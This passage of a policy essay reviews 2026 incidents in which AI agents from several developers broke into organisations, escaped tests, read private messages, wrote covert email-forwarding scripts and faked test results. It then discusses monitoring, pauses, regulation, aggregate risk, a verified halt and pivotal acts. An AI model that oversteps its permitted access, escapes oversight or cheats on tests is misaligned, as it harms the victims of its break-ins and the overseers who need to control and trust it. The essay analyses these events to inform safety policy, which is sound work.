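### Other developers

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of these incidents had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted Anthropic to check its own records, though it may already have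 been doing so.

Meta's agent, Muse, read private messages that employees had received on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One employee found out when Muse reminded them to reply to a message. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about the agent's unprompted behaviour, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. A Meta spokesman called the incidents isolated and blamed some of the posts on hallucinations, meaning things the AI had made up. According to the same article, Google's Gemini agents took part in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit, and two xAI agents tried and failed 31 times in five days to get into a security company's accounts. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

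| Incident | Responsible | Time to identify | Who disclosed it | Penalty by early December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | 9 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | None; California is suing | Training pause, more monitoring, stricter isolation of tests |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | About 2 months | OpenAI to the government, then the prime minister | None | OpenAI promises immediate notice; Australia plans new laws |
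| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months | Anthropic | None known | Some tests halted, riskier training paused |
| Signal messages | Meta | Short, as users noticed | Reuters, from staff posts | None known | Signal blocked screenshots of its app |
| Attempt on a non-profit | Google's agents; unclear if a person directed them | Unclear | Press | None known | None known |
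| Outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI | Minutes | OpenAI | None; part of California's suit | Second OpenAI pause |

The table makes culprits look easier to find than they are, because an incident that nobody noticed can't appear in it. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies may have records of many others that they haven't disclosed. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out, the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

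### Two pauses

OpenAI made several changes quickly. By 23 July it had shut down the family of experimental models mainly responsible for the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. (The length is from Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.) It also moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company began to require monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. Responders to the most severe alerts now had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

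On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published that rule, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the alert was one of the most severe, they took about four times as long as the rule allowed. The allegation is untested, but if it is right, the new monitoring worked and the reviewers responded too slowly. That is still an improvement on June, when OpenAI investigated and let the run continue.

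OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Press accounts differ on whether the September escape or earlier incidents prompted it. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

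Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A spokesperson later said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen safety, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), which relays an Axios report. More than two dozen sources had told Axios that staff at both companies were arguing over whether to release, or even train, their next models.

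OpenAI's disclosures have become more regular, but they aren't always prompt. It reported six incidents in September under a new framework, and four more in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" and took months to discover or disclose them. In November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as suspecting that training meant to make models harder to manipulate caused the behaviour.

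### What governments did

American politicians began by asking questions. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, and one of them, Josh Hawley, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Fifteen states also demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories.

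California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and stonewalling his investigation, and it blames the accident on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with his office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

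The civil penalties may be trivial. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be $400,000. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing data about possible incidents. But a court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which would be a much more serious threat.

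California also has a lot to lose by driving AI companies away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state had attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Its suit against OpenAI is therefore some evidence that a government will act against a company it depends on. The evidence would be stronger if California had won, but no court has yet ruled.

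The agent had broken no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was dangerous.

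An offence of this kind could cover developers who are mistaken about their models' safety better than ordinary criminal law, which usually requires intent or recklessness. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. An AI version would still depend on harm, but it would give companies a reason to adopt adequate procedures beforehand, however safe they thought their models were. These reforms are some way off. For example, the review says only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

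A separate parliamentary committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A version of this has happened in the United States without a law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as fulfilling it.

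thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September, which was access on the level of an employee. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These are real concessions for a company to make under an unenforceable promise, but OpenAI set the terms and could decline to renew them.

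### Why the companies changed course

OpenAI shut down models and paused training before any court or regulator had punished it, but it may still have feared the law. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The FTC's inquiry was also under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), although it is not clear whether OpenAI knew about it. The company may have wanted to look responsible by the time investigators arrived.

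OpenAI's motives for supporting new rules are harder to judge. Kwon told the Australians that the company would welcome mandatory reporting. At the end of November it called for shared limits on AI capabilities until developers prove that their safeguards are adequate, partly so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A company would ask for this if it sincerely feared the technology, but also if it had already paid for safeguards and wanted its rivals to pay as well.

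Concern for reputation explains rather well why OpenAI made one of its two main disclosures faster than the other. Everybody in the industry had already heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted its agents' involvement within a day of discovering it. The company waited until September to disclose the Medicare portal incident, which nobody had heard about. The comparison is loose, because the Hugging Face attack was far more serious and by August OpenAI had a backlog of incidents to sort through.

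Customers probably had more influence before July than after it. OpenAI found that its public product's setup could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during these hacking tests. It had built those protections for the systems customers used, but left them off in tests that customers never saw. Commercial pressure may therefore have made the products safer without protecting the laboratory.

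OpenAI also had reasons of its own to act. The agents had taken control of one of its research clusters, so it would have needed to tighten security even if nobody else had found out. The two pauses and the cancelled release were also expensive, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't acting only to impress the public. But Portfolio recounts a Reuters report that staff had warned about weak internal security before ChatGPT came out, and that some people at the company thought keeping up with competitors mattered more. Most likely, the attack made the people who were worried much harder to overrule, and publicity helped. The record doesn't show how much a threat of legal punishment added.

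### If the accident had been worse

The harm was small in both of the main cases. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, which seemed to be connected with the tests. Australia's prime minister described the Medicare breach as minor. Most of the improvement came about because the people involved survived the accident, including the security teams that compared notes on 20 July and the managers who decided to be more careful next time.

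In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents left messages in many places while trying to cheat on a test. A more capable system with longer-term plans might be careful to leave none.

It also helped that only a few companies could have built these agents, and that all of them are established businesses with something to lose. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a dog's owner is responsible when it bites, and can't excuse himself by saying that it "went rogue". That seems right, but it requires somebody to be able to identify the owner. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones that anybody can run, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Hugging Face's own investigators used a downloadable Chinese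 model to analyse the attack, because the commercial models they tried first had refused to help. If an agent built on a model like that stole a company's password and broke in, whoever was running it might never tell the victim.

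## The risk that remains and ways to reduce it without threats

Some developers could still create an unaligned AGI by accident even if threats against careless conduct worked perfectly and every developer ran the required tests, reported the results honestly and released nothing that failed.

How much risk this leaves depends on the number of projects as well as on the risk of each one. If each of N projects has a chance p of producing an unaligned AGI, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

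1 − (1 − p)^N

If each project independently carries a 1% risk of accidentally creating unaligned AGI, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6% for ten projects and 63% for 100. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true figure for a careful project. A regulator might reasonably approve any one of these projects and still be alarmed by their combined risk.

| Risk per project | 10 projects | 100 projects | 1,000 projects |
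|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Halving each project's risk from 1% to 0.5% still leaves a 39% chance that at least one of 100 projects accidentally creates unaligned AGI. Keeping that chance to 5% would require cutting each project's risk to about 0.05%. Reducing the number of projects from 100 to ten lowers the total risk about as much as making each of the 100 ten times safer. It may also be easier, because officials can count the projects they know about, but nobody can measure the risk of one.

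### Compton's limit

The last row of the table is Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to set a similar limit on the risk of losing control of AI. Even a risk of 0.05% per project is about 170 times Compton's limit. If that limit applied to the combined risk from 100 projects, each would have to keep its risk below three in a hundred million.

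The number is less well documented than its precision suggests. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine article, published 14 years after the test, in which the writer Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had come out above roughly three in a million, and that it had come out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

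Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote in the 1970s that igniting the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists had explained that burning air would always lose more energy by radiation than the reactions could supply.

Bethe's correction shows that the physicists weren't accepting a small risk of killing everybody, because they had a theory that ruled the disaster out. Nobody has a comparable theory of AGI, so a laboratory that announced a risk of three in a million would be guessing, however carefully it had tested its system.

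Economic models can produce limits nearly as strict. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs the chance of extinction against much faster growth. In one case, AI would raise growth to 30% a year, and the planner accepts a risk of immediate misalignment of at most 0.0028%, about nine times Compton's limit. That result assumes a risk aversion of 1.5. At 1 or below, the planner accepts far larger risks, because the benefit people get from becoming richer then has no ceiling. The model shows that someone can care a great deal about growth and still reject a 1% risk, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

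### Whether the risks really add up

The 63% depends on the projects failing independently, and they probably wouldn't, because laboratories that follow the same standard will tend to share its blind spots. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the required tests miss something important, and that every project has a 10% risk if this happens and no risk otherwise. Each project's average risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one unaligned AGI among 100 projects falls from 63% to about 10%.

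With ten projects the risk would be 6.5%, so in this example cutting the number of projects helps much less than before. Finding out whether the tests work would help much more, because if they don't, at least one of the 100 projects will almost certainly fail.

Later projects may also learn from earlier ones. If the first project has a 1% risk and each later one is 10% less risky than the one before, the total risk never exceeds about 9.5%, however many projects there are. If each is half as risky as the one before, the total risk stays below 2%.

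*Safety Cases* (2024) makes a related point about a single developer running many AI systems. The formula above would mislead this developer, because he may notice a failed attempt to cause a catastrophe and tighten his control of all similar systems. His risk is roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 60% chance of alerting the developer and a 30% chance of failing unnoticed. Even if the systems keep trying indefinitely, the chance that one succeeds before the first alert is 10/70, or about 14%. If only 10% of attempts alerted him, that chance would be 50%.

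Separate projects get this benefit only if somebody notices the failure, survives it and tells the others, and the others act on the lesson. OpenAI had more reason than anybody to learn from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but another of its agents escaped ten weeks later. An unaligned AGI that waits until it can win might give later projects nothing to learn from.

People might be able to contain some unaligned AGIs. Containing half of them would have the same effect as halving the risk of each project, so 100 projects would still have a 39% chance of producing one that nobody could contain. Reducing that chance to 5% would require containing about 95% of unaligned AGIs.

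Some people expect aligned AIs to manage this, because whoever had them first could use them to repair software flaws, build physical barriers against engineered diseases and gather far more resources than any newcomer. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in the MIRI draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Even where the defence would eventually win, the attackers might be ahead for a while.

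The remaining assumption is the number of projects. There are only a handful of leading developers today, and if each carried a 1% risk, five of them would carry a total risk of 4.9%. But Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, a system that costs $1 billion in computing to train now would cost about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten, even if chips got no cheaper. The trend may not last that long, but if it does, the number of projects will stay small only if somebody limits it.

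Counting projects can also understate the number of chances to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the first AGI is not dangerously misaligned, a later, more powerful one might be. If ten laboratories each release ten increasingly capable systems, there are 100 chances to fail from only ten projects.

These doubts don't eliminate the remaining risk, but they make it very hard to say whether 100 careful projects would carry a total risk of 2% or 60%.

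### Sharing safety methods

Threats can't help a laboratory that ran all the tests and wrongly concluded that its system was aligned, but a better test could. If one developer finds such a test, or a training method that reliably produces aligned systems, the others could adopt it without being threatened.

Rival governments have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments saw the value of avoiding accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

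The precedent is encouraging but fairly limited. A lock is separate from the bomb, and its designers know exactly what they want it to prevent. A method for aligning an AGI may be inseparable from the way developers build the AGI, so explaining the method could mean explaining much of how to build the AGI.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss several risks of this sort. Safety research can make AI more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improves both its safety and its performance. A rival might gain more from a shared method than the country that shared it. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons involve secrets that could leak. Somebody could also hide a back door in software the two countries develop together.

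They conclude that the most suitable areas for cooperation may be shared protocols and ways of verifying what other countries are doing with AI. Verification could support a treaty and protocols could spread good practice, but neither would align an AGI. A laboratory whose tests give false reassurance needs better tests or a better way of training its systems, and governments may be least willing to share the methods that would do most to prevent accidents.

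Whether a developer wants to share also depends on how hostile it is to its rivals. In the race model, a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it gains nothing by making the rival's AI safer. A team with any lower enmity gains something, though it may worry that its help will also let the rival catch up.

Researchers don't always have to wait for their governments before cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than scientists from any other two countries, and that Chinese scientists have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, but anyone can read them.

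Sharing has one drawback even among friends. If every laboratory uses the same method, a flaw in it becomes a flaw in all their systems. Sharing may still be worthwhile if the method is much better than what they would otherwise have used.

### Making safety cheaper

A developer who thinks the risk is tiny may still take precautions if they cost almost nothing. The overconfident developer in the earlier example valued extra testing at only 0.09. If researchers could cut the cost of that testing from 5 to 0.05, he would do it without any threat, even if he still underestimated the risk as much as before.

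A design that is both safer and more useful would be even better, because people could want it without believing in the danger. Training on people's ratings is an example. Because such a method improves both safety and performance, governments are reluctant to share it, but companies have a commercial reason to adopt it. Unfortunately, the method also makes AI more capable, so it may speed up the development of systems on which it no longer works.

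Safe designs may not be cheap. Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably a difficult technical problem, and that its hardest parts may appear only in systems too capable for humanity to recover from a failure. Researchers would have to do the alignment work before anyone built such dangerous systems, which is the main argument for a halt.

### A verified halt

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent said that slowing AI down and making laboratories adopt basic internal security would provide much of the possible reduction in risk from misalignment. Scher and colleagues have worked out what a much stronger version of this approach would involve.

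Their draft agreement starts with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. People could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those that drive cars.

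The coalition would enforce this mainly by controlling AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would check what their owners used them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading AI chip) outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think the halt would fail without it. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, 16 chips could soon do what had once taken far more. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, and would end up monitoring home computers. A single discovery could also weaken the limit by as much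 as more than a year of ordinary progress would. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, according to Scher and colleagues, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. That seems feasible, though unpleasant for the researchers. Monitoring would be much harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.

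The halt would still involve some threats. A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually whatever other means the coalition had for disrupting its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt is hopeless because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and colleagues agree that verification is necessary, so their proposal answers the second objection better than the first. A monitored halt would also prevent dangerous training directly, because even a developer who is sure his system is safe can't train it if inspectors control the chips.

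A partial halt would gain much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The total risk after the halt depends on what people do before it ends. If 100 projects resume with a 1% risk each, the total is 63% again and the halt has only postponed it. The draft therefore suggests conditions for ending the halt, such as a record of several years of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Limiting development to one project with a 1% risk would by itself reduce the total from 63% to 1%.

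The draft has serious weaknesses, and Scher and colleagues discuss most of them. It leaves existing chips intact, so a government that abandoned the agreement might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. A new kind of AI might need very little computing power. Inspectors might miss secret projects, and leaders who suspected one would be tempted to start their own. Above all, governments don't yet want such an agreement, as Scher and colleagues admit.

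### From accidents to a pivotal act

Governments can also physically stop projects without their developers' consent, such as by seizing chips or sabotaging data centres. A pivotal act would be the most extreme version of this.

If deterrence can't prevent accidents, it follows that people need something besides deterrence. It doesn't follow that they need a pivotal act. To get that far, one also has to believe that:

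- the remaining risk is too high to accept, even after allowing for shared failures, learning and containment;
- better methods, regulation or a halt won't reduce it enough in time;
- somebody will have an aligned AGI powerful enough to stop all other projects before an unaligned one takes over;
- the developers will know that it is aligned;
- the act will work, keep working, and not provoke something worse;
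- the people in charge of the AGI won't abuse their power afterwards.

The belief that the developers will know their AGI is aligned is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If careful laboratories can be wrong about their systems, so can the laboratory that plans a pivotal act, and it would be giving its system an exceptionally dangerous job. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and causes a catastrophe. If ten other projects each have a 1% chance of causing one, their combined risk is 9.6%, so the laboratory would be taking a slightly larger risk than it removed. With 100 other projects, the combined risk would be 63%, and removing it would be worth the 10% risk if everything else on the list were true.

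To address this, supporters of pivotal acts want to find the smallest task that would be enough. Developers would then only have to get the AGI to do that one job without killing anybody, rather than align it with human values in general.

It is hard to find a job that small. Burning the world's GPUs, Yudkowsky's example, wouldn't be enough, because governments would treat the attackers as enemies and rebuild the chip factories, probably more urgently than before. To stop them, the AGI would have to defeat or win over every major government, and its owners would then be running something close to a world government. Supporters have also mentioned mass persuasion, and tiny machines that would keep destroying GPUs and do little else. Either would have to keep working for decades against clever people trying to get around it.

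Planning a pivotal act could do harm long before anyone can carry one out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force needs staff who are comfortable with that, and such people may find it hard to trust outsiders or, as the laboratory grows, each other. They will be under pressure to act before a rival stops them. The rivals will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, which will give them more reason to build AGI first.

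In the race model, doubling the enmity between teams can triple the risk of disaster. A plan to prevent such a disaster could therefore make it more likely if the plan increases enmity.

Opponents of pivotal acts can still accept some plans for destroying hardware. A government or an international body could prepare to disable a data centre in an emergency, such as when an AGI had escaped or a reckless country was about to build one. Such preparations risk causing fear and racing mainly when AI companies make them. A company with strong evidence of danger, such as dangerous capabilities in its weaker systems, could show it to officials instead of waiting for an AGI and acting alone.

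### Regulation and its speed

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory would rather rely on governments. In the 2025 podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, he discusses a binding international treaty and how it might work when many countries would be tempted to break it.

The case for putting regulation first is that the world will need it whether or not somebody solves alignment. One aligned AGI doesn't stop another group from building an unaligned one. Unless its owners carry out a pivotal act, or its defences prove good enough, governments will still have to keep dangerous systems away from anyone who might run them carelessly. Rules that can do that could also halt development at the leading laboratories. An aligned AGI might still help enforce the rules, for example by detecting secret projects, but it would operate under a legal authority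 rather than whichever company built it first.

Regulation this strong is itself dangerous, because an authority that could prevent anyone from building AGI, perhaps for generations, would need surveillance powers that a tyrant could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement carries some of this risk, but they think the present course carries more, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This is a fair reply to someone who favours a pivotal act, which would concentrate power at least as much, but it is less convincing to people who expect AI to develop slowly and control of it to remain widely shared.

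The usual reply is that institutions are too slow. Governments have failed to ban gain-of-function research worldwide, although it can make germs more dangerous, everybody understands what a plague is, and there is far less money in it than in AI. If they can't do that, they may not be able to halt AI over a danger many voters have never thought about. On this view, the drawbacks of acting alone don't rule it out, because one determined group might still be far more likely to succeed than all the major governments together, even after its rivals had reacted to the plan.

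The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Australia took two months after learning of the Medicare breach just to promise new laws, which is quick for a government, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took over its servers in hours.

How much this matters depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. If AI systems take several years to go from causing minor break-ins to being able to overpower humanity, governments will get some warnings and have time to react to them. If the change takes a few weeks, they probably won't. But a sudden jump would be nearly as big a problem for a plan that relies on a pivotal act, because the developers would have the same few weeks to find out whether their own AGI was aligned.
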